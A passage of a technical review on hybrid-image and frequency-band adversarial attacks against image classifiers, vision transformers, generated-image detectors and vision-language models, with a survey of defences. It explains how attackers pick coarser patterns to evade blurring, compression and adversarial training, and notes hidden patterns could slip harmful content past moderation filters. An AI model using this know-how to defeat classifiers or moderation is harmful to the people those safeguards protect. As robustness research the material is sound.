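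This shows that detail can change a first guess based on coarse content, but it doesn't test two conflicting objects, because both bands came from the same photograph of a spider. A blurred tarantula and a blurred barn spider may look so alike that the low band hardly separates them, and "barn spider" may be just the network's default for a dark shape with legs. In the two-input classifier, this corresponds to a low-band gap close to zero, where the high band determines the answer whatever its weight. A teapot and a mastiff differ much more in their coarse content, so the spider result doesn't predict which class the network would choose for a hybrid of those two.

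The same study also attacked photographs that a network could already recognise from a narrow low-frequency band, changing them by about 3 levels on average. When the attacked images were filtered to keep only the lowest frequencies, the network still labelled them correctly. It began to mislabel them as the filter let in higher frequencies.

For attacks on the ring from 105 to 120 cycles, this outcome is almost guaranteed, because a low-pass filter below 105 cycles removes the whole perturbation. Attacks on the lowest ring, from 0 to 15 cycles, are more informative. The filter lets that perturbation through first, yet the network still recognised the object from the lowest frequencies and failed once finer detail was added. Apparently, a change to coarse content can alter how a network responds to finer detail. The published plots cover only a few photographs, so we don't know how common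 this is.

Only a hybrid of two different photographs can test which class is predicted when the low and high frequencies point to different classes. The bull mastiff swap is such a test, and the predicted class was the donor's at most 6.1% of the time.

### Predictive features that people do not use

A hybrid's donor detail may look like meaningless grain to a person but still be useful evidence to a network. According to the CIFAR-10 study, training aims only to reduce a network's loss on the labels, so the network learns to use any signal that helps, including fine detail that people can't see. If that detail occurs across a whole class, rather than only in individual training pictures, it also helps on new pictures, so using it is not overfitting.

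Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had argued more generally, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which predict the label but which a small change can alter. As Zhang, Luo and colleagues summarise the result, a network that learns only such features can still perform and generalise well, but is vulnerable to attack. In the two-input classifier, $v$ is a non-robust feature. A shift of 1 takes a typical teapot's $v$ from 0.5 to −0.5 and reverses the class it indicates, while the same shift takes $u$ only from 5 to 4.

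Non-robust features don't have to be high-frequency, but the CIFAR-10 study suggested that the features people miss lie in the high band. If so, a new network should be able to learn something about the donor's class from a hybrid's high band. A tester could make many hybrids within a budget, label each with its donor's class, train a network on them and test it on ordinary photographs. Accuracy above chance would show that usable class information remains after clipping. Luo's high-band training set resembles this experiment without a budget, and it led to poor generalisation, so the test may not succeed.

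A network can also be sensitive to frequencies from which it learned nothing about any class. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained a network on photographs with no content above 65 cycles, then attacked it with perturbations aimed only at higher frequencies. Its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 1.7%. The network had never seen photographic detail in that range, so it could not have learned class features there and had no reason to learn to ignore those frequencies. Some of the perturbation will have leaked below 65 cycles, but the result still weakens any argument from "high-frequency changes cause errors" to "the network uses high-frequency class information".

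For this reason, the success of an untargeted attack is weak support for the explanation. A wrong label is better evidence if someone could have predicted it from the added detail. LFAA's targeted results meet that standard, although its generator may also use low frequencies. HIT's many "shower curtain" labels come close, but Zhang and colleagues noticed that the added detail resembled shower curtains only after the attack.

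### Adversarial frequencies depend on the dataset

According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues' account of *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021), the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and are not, in general, either high or low. The paper rejects the common view that these perturbations are high-frequency noise.

In the two-input classifier too, the band that gives an attacker the most effect per unit of change depends on the pictures, because it is the one with the largest $\Delta/\sigma^2$. If the low-band spread were 2 instead of 10, the low band's weight would be $10/4 = 2.5$, compared with 1 for the high band. A gradient attack would then put most of its change into coarse content. This could happen in a dataset where every object has the same pose, size and background, so coarse appearance hardly varies within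 a class.

The ImageNet results are also consistent with this. An attack aimed at frequencies below 15 cycles reduced the standard network's accuracy to 17.5% without targeting fine detail. Because of this dependence on the dataset, a hybrid-image success rate measured on ImageNet photographs gives little guidance for medical scans or satellite images, where other frequencies may predict the class. A tester would first have to measure which bands do so in those images.

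### Texture bias

In the HIT paper, Zhang and colleagues also appeal to texture bias, the finding that ImageNet networks rely more on local texture than on overall shape. The usual source for this finding is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). Zhang and colleagues reason that texture is high-frequency, so a bias towards texture is a bias towards the high band.

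That step is doubtful because the two bands are separated by how quickly brightness alternates, not by how detail is arranged, which is what distinguishes texture from shape. If a zebra fills the frame and has ten broad stripes on its flank, the stripes are texture but lie below HIT's cutoff. Outlines, which are part of shape, are partly high-frequency. A network could therefore depend on texture and still rely mostly on the low band.

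The standard network's scores support treating texture and high frequency as separate ideas. The network scores only 0.4% on content above 65 cycles, which includes a photograph's finest texture, such as short fur and fabric weave. It scores 63.1% on content below 65 cycles, which includes outlines and coarser texture. If texture does drive the network's decisions, then either most of that texture must lie at middle frequencies, or the network must need coarser content to make use of fine texture. The block-shuffled donors suggested earlier would test texture more directly.

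### What the argument supports once the change has a budget

These objections don't refute the claim that small changes to fine detail can change a network's label because the detail predicts the class and the network combines it with coarse content. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the high band dominates classification, except at a cutoff as low as HIT's. Pasting a photograph's fine detail into another image also won't necessarily produce the photograph's label, and the two-input classifier can show why.

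By the earlier bell-curve estimate, a swap under a budget of 16 leaves about 0.65 of the source's high band and adds about 0.35 of the donor's. For a typical teapot and a typical mastiff, the high-band number becomes

$$v = 0.65 \times 0.5 - 0.35 \times 0.5 = 0.15.$$

This is still positive, which favors "teapot". Even with a weight of 4 on the more reliable high band, the hybrid scores $0.5 + 4 \times 0.15 = 1.1$, so the classifier outputs "teapot". A full swap would have given a score of −1.5.

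To change the classification to "mastiff" under this budget, the donor's $v$ would have to be below about −1.29, which means evidence for "mastiff" 2.6 times as strong as a typical mastiff's. Only about 6% of mastiff photographs in the example are that extreme. That figure is close to the measured rates for the bull mastiff swap only by coincidence, and a real classifier distinguishes 1,000 classes. But the example explains how a donor photograph can fail even when fine detail is highly predictive.

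LFAA's generator can search for detail that raises the surrogate's score for "mastiff" well beyond what a typical photograph of a mastiff would produce.

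## Testing which band a network follows, and which a person follows

The bull mastiff swap used one donor and one filter, so it can't show how much coarse content a network needs before its label follows the low band. A fuller test uses many pairs of photographs and varies the cutoff. It has no perturbation budget, because it measures which band the label follows and the change can be visible.

### The crossing-point test

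The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose photographs from several classes that the network labels correctly when whole, and rescale them to the same overall contrast.
2. Pair each photograph with one from a different class.
3. At each cutoff, add the low band of the first photograph to the high band of the second. Then exchange their roles, so that each pair gives two hybrids.
4. Run the hybrids through the network and count the labels that match the low-band photograph, the high-band photograph and neither.
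5. Plot the first two shares against the cutoff and find where they are equal. This cutoff is the crossing point.

With a cutoff of zero, the hybrid is simply the second photograph, and with a cutoff above the highest frequency, it is the first. Somewhere in between, the network must switch from mostly giving one label to mostly giving the other. These invented counts are for 1,000 hybrids at each cutoff:

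| Cutoff, cycles per image width | Low-band class | High-band class | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 520 | 330 |
| 12 | 260 | 340 | 400 |
| 16 | 380 | 240 | 380 |
| 24 | 560 | 110 | 330 |

The high-band class leads by 80 at 12 cycles and trails by 140 at 16. A straight line between those points puts the crossing at about 13.5 cycles, where each class gets about 30% of the labels.

A low crossing point means a narrow range of coarse content is enough to outweigh everything finer. A crossing point of 13.5 cycles means that the content below that frequency and the content above it influence the label about equally, not that the network relies on detail near 13.5 cycles.

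A network can also give both bands equal influence and still be much easier to attack through fine detail, as with the two-input classifier in the previous section.

### What distorts the crossing point

If one photograph has more contrast than the other, the crossing point shifts towards it. In the two-input classifier, a typical teapot's low band and a typical mastiff's high band give a tied score of zero. If the mastiff photograph had twice the contrast, its high-band number would be −1 instead of −0.5, and the score would fall to −0.5. The rescaling in the first step prevents this. It has to come before the split, because making the two bands equally strong afterwards would produce an image with far more fine detail than any ordinary photograph.

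Networks also assign some labels too readily. If a network tends to label any dark shape with legs "barn spider", a hybrid containing a barn spider will often get that label whichever band the spider is in. Using each photograph for the low band in one hybrid and the high band in another largely cancels this bias. The tester should also count how often each class appears as a label for hybrids that contain no picture of it, since random guesses in a ten-class test match each photograph 10% of the time.

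The filter can also affect the result, through ringing or overlap between the bands. Misalignment between the two images may confuse the network even when both have the same class. A useful control is to combine two different photographs of the same class at every cutoff. If accuracy drops in the middle of the range, the filter or the misalignment is causing errors. Repeating the test with the other kind of filter shows how much the crossing point depends on the filter.

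The results should also include the share of "neither" labels. Two networks can both cross at 14 cycles, one with 45% of labels for each class and the other with 5%. The second network rarely recognises either photograph, so its crossing point means little.

### Standard and robust networks

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (2023), Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues used this test to study why some networks resist attacks better than others. This group, separate from the one behind F-mixup, paired random images from different classes, used a sharp Fourier mask to combine each pair, and called the crossing point the reversal frequency.

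The first comparison used networks trained to resemble an animal's visual system. One was a ResNet-18 trained on grey CIFAR-10 pictures, with an extra loss term that rewarded it for representing two pictures similarly when a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. The other was a VGG-19 trained on grey TinyImageNet pictures and also trained to predict recorded responses from a monkey's visual cortex. Each was compared with an ordinary counterpart. The paper gives crossing points as a fraction of the highest frequency along a row of pixels, and the table converts them to cycles per image width. The last column gives the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, on a scale of 0 to 255.

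| Network | Crossing point, fraction | Crossing point, cycles per image width | Smallest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.528 | 8.4 | 1.34 |
| ResNet-18, mouse data | 0.371 | 5.9 | 3.09 |
| VGG-19, standard | 0.426 | 13.6 | 1.93 |
| VGG-19, monkey data | 0.376 | 12.0 | 2.64 |

The mouse data lowered the crossing point by 30% and more than doubled the perturbation needed for an error. The monkey data had a smaller effect on both. The reported uncertainty in the crossing points, at most 0.003, comes from pairing the images in four different ways, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the same network were trained again.

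The difference between the animals makes sense given their neurons' preferred frequencies and the size of the images they saw. Li and colleagues cite typical preferred frequencies of 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle for neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex and 2.43 for the monkey's. The mouse saw images about 67.5 degrees tall, which gives 2.7 cycles per image. The monkey saw images 6.7 degrees tall, which gives 16.3. The mouse data therefore pushed the network towards much coarser content.

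They then tested publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. The seven adversarially trained ones, which had learned from adversarial examples with correct labels, all had lower crossing points than the standard networks. So did two networks trained to withstand noise, fog and other common image damage. The paper plots these crossing points without listing their values. It also includes networks that apply a fixed blur to their input. These are a good check on the test because a network that receives little fine detail should have a low crossing point.

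The link between robustness and a preference for coarse content was weaker on ImageNet. Two adversarially trained networks had lower crossing points than the standard one but did worse on damaged images, perhaps because their accuracy on undamaged images was already low. Li and colleagues conclude that a simple division into low and high frequencies explains less for larger images. Their monkey-trained network also became more robust with only a small shift in its crossing point, so a preference for coarse content can't fully explain robustness.

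Cycles per image seem to be a better unit than cycles per pixel for comparing crossing points across datasets. The two standard networks crossed at 8.4 cycles per image on images 32 pixels wide and 13.6 on images 64 pixels wide. The earlier estimate for a network with 224-pixel images, based on its accuracy with each band alone, was about 17.5. From the smallest images to the largest, the width grows sevenfold, while the crossing point only doubles in cycles per image and falls from 0.26 to 0.08 in cycles per pixel, although the networks and classes also differ.

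Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, used another kind of swap to study adversarial training. They exchanged frequency bands between a CIFAR-10 picture and its own adversarial version, so both bands showed the same object. The adversarial version's middle and high frequencies caused most of the errors in a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of them in an adversarially trained one. This fits the lower crossing points of adversarially trained networks, and it means an attacker limited to fine detail should find such networks harder to fool.

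### Vision transformers

The same study compared four convolutional networks with three vision transformers by attacking each network, passing the adversarial images through a sharp low-pass filter, and gradually letting in higher frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the convolutional networks first rose to about 40% as the picture became clearer, then fell to zero as the filter let in more of the perturbation. At the lowest frequencies, the convolutional networks were as accurate on adversarial images as on ordinary ones, while the transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the adversarial images.

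Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks fool transformers through changes at low and middle frequencies, and convolutional networks through changes at middle and high ones. They found this pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with four attack methods. But each attack used the target network's own gradient, so the perturbation differed between networks. The result may reflect which frequencies the attack changed most as well as which ones the network depends on.

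The band swap covered only ResNet-18, so we also don't know which class a transformer would choose for a hybrid of two photographs. The crossing-point test would be a fairer comparison because convolutional networks and transformers would receive identical images. If transformers have lower crossing points, a HIT success rate measured on convolutional networks would probably overstate the threat to transformers.

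### Detectors of generated images

Hybrid images can also test classifiers that don't recognise objects. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) tested detectors that distinguish real photographs from generated images. Each detector adds a simple classifier to a large pretrained vision model, either DINOv3 or MetaCLIP 2.

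Each matching pair consisted of a real photograph and a copy regenerated from it with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The generator added noise to the photograph part of the way along a fixed path, then removed the noise to produce a clean image. The copy looks almost identical to the photograph, but the detector usually classifies it as fake. Because the two images line up, swapping their bands creates few of the false edges that are a major weakness of hybrids made from unrelated photographs.

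The detectors mostly followed the low band. Putting the real photograph's lowest frequencies, up to a normalised cutoff of 0.05, into a regenerated image was enough to move the decision from fake towards real. When the regenerated image supplied the low frequencies and the real photograph supplied the rest, the fake score rose quickly as the cutoff increased and levelled off at 0.25.

Resizing may explain part of that levelling-off. The photographs were 512 pixels wide, but the detectors take images 224 pixels wide, which can hold at most 112 cycles along a row, or 0.22 cycles per pixel of the original photograph. If the paper's cutoffs are in cycles per pixel, most of the content above 0.25 never reached the detector. But resizing can't explain the change at 0.05, so Cozzolino and colleagues still have good evidence that these detectors use coarse traces of the generator. This evidence also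 shows that modern image models don't always rely on fine detail, and that the band they use depends on the task.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and answer questions about it in words. The closest tests to a hybrid experiment hide a coarse pattern in a picture instead of combining two photographs. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in generated scenes and in noise textures. The characters are mainly low-frequency, while the background adds strong fine detail. These are the percentages of characters read correctly by four of the six models and by ten people:

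| Reader | Plain characters | Hidden in a scene | Hidden in a scene, with filtered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 97.7 | 4.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.1 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 |
| People | not tested | 99.0 | not tested |

For the last column, the models also received three copies of the image that a program had low-pass filtered and shrunk by different amounts. The large improvement shows that the models could read many of the characters once the fine detail was weaker. *SemVink* (2025) reports an even larger improvement on a smaller test of 112 images with hidden text or objects. Leading models scored between 0 and 5.36% on these images, and shrinking the images raised accuracy above 99%.

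Tu and colleagues attribute the failures to a bias in the models' attention towards high-frequency backgrounds, but their own results suggest that the size of the hidden characters also matters. For the largest characters, the small Qwen3-VL-8B model scored 42.8% with filtering alone, 31.8% with shrinking alone and 77.2% with both. If the fine background were the only problem, filtering alone should have been enough. Against noise backgrounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of the small characters but only 1.7% of the large ones, so these models may have trouble joining up a shape that covers much of the picture.

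The people in this study didn't always see the characters immediately either. They noticed the background first and found the characters by squinting or moving back. The models couldn't do anything equivalent until the researchers gave them altered copies of the images. All the models in the table date from 2025, so later models need separate tests, preferably with hybrids of two photographs.

### Comparing networks with people

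One proposed reason for the difference between people and networks is that people grow up seeing blurred images as well as sharp ones. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, tested this by training three MobileNet networks on ImageNet. The standard network was trained only on sharp photographs. The second was trained on strongly blurred photographs first and then on progressively sharper ones. The third followed the same progression, but every later stage also included some of the blurred photographs.

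Showing the blurred photographs only at the start didn't help. The second network's accuracy on the most blurred images, which kept content up to about 6 cycles per image width, dropped to zero as soon as training moved on from them. The third network reached 32% on these images, compared with 0% for the standard network, but its accuracy on sharp images was lower, at 51% instead of 60%.

They then gave the networks 18 hybrids, split at about 10 cycles per image width. Nine had the same low band and different high bands, and the other nine had the same high band and different low bands. They compared the networks' internal responses to each pair of hybrids instead of counting labels. The standard network's responses differed when the high band changed but were similar when only the low band changed. The third network responded to changes in either band.

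This shows which differences the networks respond to, but not which class they would predict. A single cutoff also isn't enough to locate a crossing point, and 18 images are a small sample.

Avberšek and colleagues also asked 28 people to sort blurred images into ten classes after seeing each for 150 milliseconds. On the most blurred images, people were nearly three times as accurate as the standard network, and the third network was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people. The participants used their own screens, and the researchers could not control how far away they sat.

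People use both coarse content and fine detail to recognise objects, and they sometimes use fine detail better than a network does. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, tested people and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on single frequency bands. In a band of roughly 21 to 42 cycles per image width, people recognised objects better than the network did, even when it had been trained on both blurred and sharp images. Adding blurred images to the training gave the network a human-like tolerance of blur but did little to help it recognise objects from fine detail alone.

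### What a person sees at different distances

A person's crossing point can't be given in cycles per image alone, because it changes with viewing distance. What matters to the eye is the number of cycles per degree of visual angle. For an image of width $w$ at distance $D$, with a cutoff of $N$ cycles per image width, this is

$$f_{\text{eye}} = \frac{N}{2\arctan(w/2D)},$$

with the angle in degrees. An image 10.5 centimetres wide spans 10 degrees at a distance of 60 centimetres, so HIT's cutoff of 14 cycles is at 1.4 cycles per degree. *BAIT* (2026) explains the effect of moving away: the frequencies reaching the eye rise, and the viewer needs more contrast to make out the same detail.

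Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the faintest contrast a person can detect at a given frequency. With unhurried viewing, it peaks at around 3 cycles per degree, and normal eyesight reaches its limit at roughly 30. For the same 299-pixel image, the donor's detail lies between the last two columns of this table:

| Distance | Width of the image, degrees | Cutoff, cycles per degree | Finest detail along a row, cycles per degree |
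|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| 60 cm | 10 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 1.3 m | 4.6 | 3 | 32 |
| 3 m | 2 | 7 | 75 |
| 6 m | 1 | 14 | 149 |
| 13 m | 0.5 | 30 | 323 |

At 60 centimetres, all of the donor's detail is in a range that people see well, and their sensitivity peaks inside the donor's band. From about 1.3 metres, the peak is in the source's band, and moving further back weakens the donor more than the source. The donor's finest lines disappear first. Its coarsest lines may remain faintly visible until about 13 metres, though most viewers would probably recognise only the source well before that.

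As a viewer moves away from an image, fine lines disappear before coarse ones. HIT's default circles, if evenly spaced, make about 72 cycles per image width, or 7 cycles per degree when viewed from 60 centimetres. They reach the limit of normal eyesight at about 2.5 metres, so someone at a desk will see them, but a person across the room may see only the original scene.

Viewing time also matters. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which people saw images 3 degrees wide for 200 milliseconds. At such short exposures, people are more sensitive to contrast at low frequencies, and a Gaussian blur with a sigma of about 2.5 pixels approximates this sensitivity well. On an image 224 pixels wide, the blur's cutoff is about 17 cycles, close to HIT's. People therefore received much of HIT's high band at reduced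 strength, while the networks received it at full strength.

Blurring the images by that amount made a large vision transformer's answers more like people's. The benchmark includes pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 60% to 96%, which is also the share for people. The model and people also agreed more on which images they got wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people.

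Part of that second gain may come simply from the model's accuracy moving closer to people's. The blur lowered it from 78% to 72%, the human average, and Wolff and colleagues point out that high agreement on errors requires similar accuracy. The shift towards shape is harder to explain this way. At least some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision in this benchmark comes from showing the model detail that people had little chance to see.

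Viewing conditions can therefore make a network look better or worse. People who see a small hybrid briefly tend to give the source's label, so a network that gives the donor's label appears to be wrong. If they look at the same hybrid for longer on a large screen, they may give the donor's label too.

### When a hybrid has no single correct label

An adversarial example needs a correct label that the alteration leaves unchanged. An unclipped hybrid of a teapot and a bull mastiff may have no such label. If people name the mastiff from nearby and the teapot from across the room, a network that answers "bull mastiff" agrees with the nearby viewers. Its answer shows which band it followed, but the answer counts as an error only if there is a reason to prefer the distant view.

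A budget usually solves this problem because it limits how much of the donor appears in the image. With a budget of 16, a photographic swap should leave the source's fine detail stronger than the donor's, so most people should still see a teapot. HIT's circles are easier to notice, but they don't form a second object that people could label instead. People could still mislabel some images, because even within the budget, a strong donor could be easier to see than a faint source, such as a white teapot on a white cloth.

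The most direct way to check which class people see is to show them the finished hybrids at a stated size, distance and exposure time, and ask them to choose between the source's class, the donor's class, both and neither. The tester sets a threshold in advance, for example that 90% of viewers must choose the source's class at every distance that matters for the claim. Hybrids that pass can count towards an attack's success rate. The others can still be used in a crossing-point test, which doesn't need a correct label.

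A network's label for an unclipped hybrid can still be clearly wrong if it fits neither photograph. For example, "umbrella" is wrong at any viewing distance for a hybrid of a teapot and a mastiff, provided that people can recognise at least one of the two and don't see an umbrella.

In content moderation, both labels may be correct. Tu and colleagues warn that people could use hidden patterns to get harmful content past automatic filters. If a picture shows a harmless street up close and a threatening message from further away, a moderation system has to detect the message even if it labels the street correctly.

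## Defending a classifier against high-band replacement

A hybrid-image attack puts most of its new detail into the high band, so a defender can remove that band or train the network to rely on it less. Both defenses stop some hybrids, but an attacker can often evade them with a coarser pattern.

### Filtering the input

The easiest defence is to compress or blur every image before it reaches the classifier, which requires no retraining. Zhang and colleagues tried three such filters in front of their ten ImageNet networks. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a 5 by 5 Gaussian blur did not protect effectively against HIT. A 17 by 17 blur helped against finely tiled circles, but it made the attack with one large set of circles more effective. The paper reports the success rates only in a plot.

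The cutoffs explain most of this pattern. If the 5 by 5 filter follows the same formula as HIT's own, its sigma is 1 pixel and its cutoff is 56 cycles across a 299-pixel image, while the 17 by 17 filter's cutoff is 14. The table shows how much amplitude each blur keeps at the main frequency estimated earlier for the circles.

| Tiles | Main frequency, cycles per image width | Kept by the 5 × 5 blur | Kept by the 17 × 17 blur |
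|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 12 | 97% | 60% |
| 2 × 2 | 24 | 88% | 13% |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | 60% | almost none |
| 6 × 6 | 72 | 32% | almost none |

HIT replaces everything above about 14 cycles, and the small blur keeps most of the content between 14 and 56 cycles. This doesn't fully explain why the default 6 by 6 pattern survived, since the blur should remove two thirds of its main wave. The remaining third may be enough, or the blur may harm the source about as much as it weakens the circles.

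JPEG compression fails for a different reason. It removes faint detail more than fine detail. Within each 8 by 8 block, it rounds every cosine wave's coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step. At 72 cycles per image width, a vertical stripe with an amplitude of 16 levels has a coefficient of about 90. The step in the standard brightness table at quality 75 is 12, so rounding changes the stripe by at most 7%. Rounding would erase the stripe only if its amplitude were about 1 level or less.

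The large blur's effect on the coarsest pattern follows from using the attacker's own filter as the defence. Let $A$ be the filter's gain at some frequency. Before clipping, a hybrid contains the share $A$ of the source's wave and $1-A$ of the donor's. Blurring it again multiplies both by $A$:

$$\text{source: } A^2, \qquad \text{donor: } A(1-A).$$

The donor's share is at most a quarter, but it exceeds the source's at every frequency above the cutoff, where $A$ is below one half. A coarse pattern survives best because much of its energy is near the cutoff, while the blur removes nearly all of the source's remaining fine detail. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation in words.

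A wide blur also lowers a standard network's accuracy on ordinary images, as the frequency-ring experiments showed. A tester should therefore run unaltered images through the filter too, so that errors caused by the defence aren't counted as successes for the attack.

### Training on hybrids

Training on hybrids is meant to change what the network learns, and it leaves test images intact. *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023) describes a simple version called HybridAugment, which makes hybrids from random pairs of photographs in the current batch and trains the network on both the hybrids and the unaltered batch. Each hybrid keeps the label of the photograph that supplied the low band, so the network should learn to discount the misleading detail from the other photograph. Using the high-band photograph's label instead sharply reduced performance. A second variant makes each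 hybrid from two differently altered copies of one photograph, and the two variants work best together.

HybridAugment++ also separates each wave's amplitude from its phase. The phase determines where the wave's bright and dark stripes fall, and it carries most of the information about where things are in the picture. The method combines the phase of the first photograph's low band with amplitudes from a second photograph, then adds the high band of a third. The label still comes from the first photograph, which encourages the network to rely on coarse layout.

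These training hybrids are much milder than HIT's. Yucel and colleagues blur with a 3 by 3 kernel and a sigma of half a pixel. That kernel keeps at least 57% of the amplitude of every wave that runs along a row or column, so it has no half-amplitude cutoff in those directions. It puts less than 1% of a wave's amplitude into the high band at HIT's cutoff, and about 20% at the frequency of HIT's default circles. A network trained this way is therefore trained only on weak versions of the swap that HIT performs.

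Robustmix, which Ngnawé, Heek and colleagues (2023), in *Robustmix*, developed from mixup, gives the high band some influence on the label. It draws a new cutoff $c$ at random for each batch and blends two photographs in different proportions below and above it:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{low}_c\big(\lambda_L x_1 + (1-\lambda_L)x_2\big) + \text{high}_c\big(\lambda_H x_1 + (1-\lambda_H)x_2\big).$$

The training label is also a mixture, with each band weighted by its share of the photographs' energy. If a hybrid has a teapot's low band and a mastiff's high band, and the low band holds 80% of the energy, the label is 80% "teapot" and 20% "mastiff". The extra computation is about 0.2 billion operations per image, compared with 3.87 billion for one forward pass through ResNet-50.

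The table gives ImageNet results for ResNet-50. Mean corruption error (mCE) averages a network's error, relative to AlexNet's, over 15 kinds of image damage such as noise, blur and fog, so lower is better. The first four rows come from Yucel and colleagues and the last three from Ngnawé and colleagues, who trained for longer.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 80.6 |
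| HybridAugment, both variants | 76.8% | 71.2 |
| HybridAugment++, both variants | 76.3% | 67.3 |
| HybridAugment++, stronger blur | 74.5% | 65.8 |
| Standard, 600 passes | 76.3% | 78.1 |
| Mixup, 600 passes | 78.2% | 67.5 |
| Robustmix, 600 passes | 77.1% | 61.2 |

Both methods make ResNet-50 more tolerant of image damage without lowering its ordinary accuracy, except when HybridAugment++ uses a stronger blur. (Yucel and colleagues call this a "higher cut-off frequency", but a stronger blur lowers the cutoff as defined here.) HybridAugment++ also lowered the mCE of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from 59.5 to 54.8, but reduced its accuracy by 0.6 points.

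A plain swap does worse than these results suggest. When Ngnawé and colleagues simplified Robustmix to combine the low band of one photograph with the high band of another, accuracy fell to 68.6% with labels weighted by energy and 74.8% with labels weighted by the cutoff. The respective mCEs, 75.3 and 77.5, were only slightly better than with standard training. HybridAugment may avoid this drop in accuracy because its filter exchanges so little and because half of its training loss comes from unaltered photographs.

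Tolerance of fog and noise doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker. Yucel and colleagues tested that separately on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. They combined every method with adversarial training by the fast gradient sign method:

| Training | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| With HybridAugment, pairs only | 85.5% | 42.1% |
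| With HybridAugment, both variants | 85.0% | 44.8% |
| With HybridAugment++, pairs only | 85.4% | 43.5% |
| With HybridAugment++, both variants | 82.8% | 46.0% |

Swapping bands between pairs of photographs, the version closest to a hybrid-image attack, slightly lowered accuracy under attack. The best combination raised it by 2.8 points. Nearly all the resistance came from adversarial training, so these figures don't support using hybrids alone as a defence. Ngnawé and colleagues say that Robustmix can also increase adversarial robustness, but they don't report accuracy under attack in their main results.

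Zhang and colleagues suggest adding HIT's own images to the training set with their correct labels. This would probably protect against the circles in that set, but the attacker could draw something else.

### Adversarial training and denoising networks

Adversarial training takes much more computation because it generates new attacks as the network learns. Zhang and colleagues tested HIT, with a budget of 16, on six networks that had some form of this training. The first three learned partly from adversarial examples made on other networks. The last three learned from stronger attacks made on themselves, and two of those also have denoising blocks, which are layers that smooth the network's internal feature maps. The table gives error rates in per cent. Its last column shows the strongest transfer attack in the comparison, which used four surrogate models.

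| Network | Unaltered images | HIT | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, trained with three models | 2.7 | 61.1 | 70.0 |
| Inception-v3, trained with four models | 3.1 | 61.9 | 69.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained with several models | 0.8 | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-152, no denoising blocks | 14.5 | 20.7 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-152, denoising blocks | 11.5 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, denoising blocks throughout | 8.7 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
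| Average | 6.90 | 36.91 | 40.20 |

The average of 36.91% combines two groups with very different results. HIT added 47 to 59 percentage points of error in the first three networks, but only 5 to 6 in the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current defences have not achieved real security, which is fair for the first group. In the second, adversarial training on strong attacks resisted HIT well. The denoising blocks explain little of this resistance, since the ResNet-152 without them lost only about one point more than the one with them.

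The attack also needed coarser patterns. HIT's default pattern has 6 by 6 tiles, but Zhang and colleagues used 2 by 2 tiles against the first group and a single tile against the second. Fine patterns did badly. For example, rhombuses in 7 by 7 tiles fooled the first group on only 6.61% of images. This fits the lower crossing points of adversarially trained networks. However, the researchers chose these tile sizes, like the default pattern, on the same networks they were testing.

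Wang and colleagues tested LFAA against seven defences, again with a budget of 16 and a generator trained on ResNet-50. The rates below are for targeted attacks. The figures for feature distillation, a JPEG-based compression method, are inferred from the published averages.

| Defence | How it works | LFAA | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarial | Trains on adversarial examples | 24.2% | 15.9% |
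| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble | Trains on examples from several models | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| HGD | Removes noise with a trained network | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| R&P | Resizes and pads at random | 57.5% | 38.3% |
| NIPS-r3 | Transforms the input | 57.1% | 37.1% |
| Feature distillation | Compresses the input | about 22% | about 16% |
| NRP | Rebuilds the image with a trained network | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Average | | 36.8% | 29.4% |

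LFAA's lead comes mainly from R&P and NIPS-r3, where it beat C-GSP by about 20 points. C-GSP did better against NRP and the ensemble-trained network. Wang and colleagues think LFAA's patterns survive these defences because they contain more information about the target class. The patterns may also survive because they are coarser or stronger after the transformation, but the test didn't measure this.

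HIT's 36.91% and LFAA's 36.8% are close by coincidence. The two attacks faced different defences, and LFAA's rate is for targeted attacks, which makes it much more impressive.

### Attacks below the cutoff

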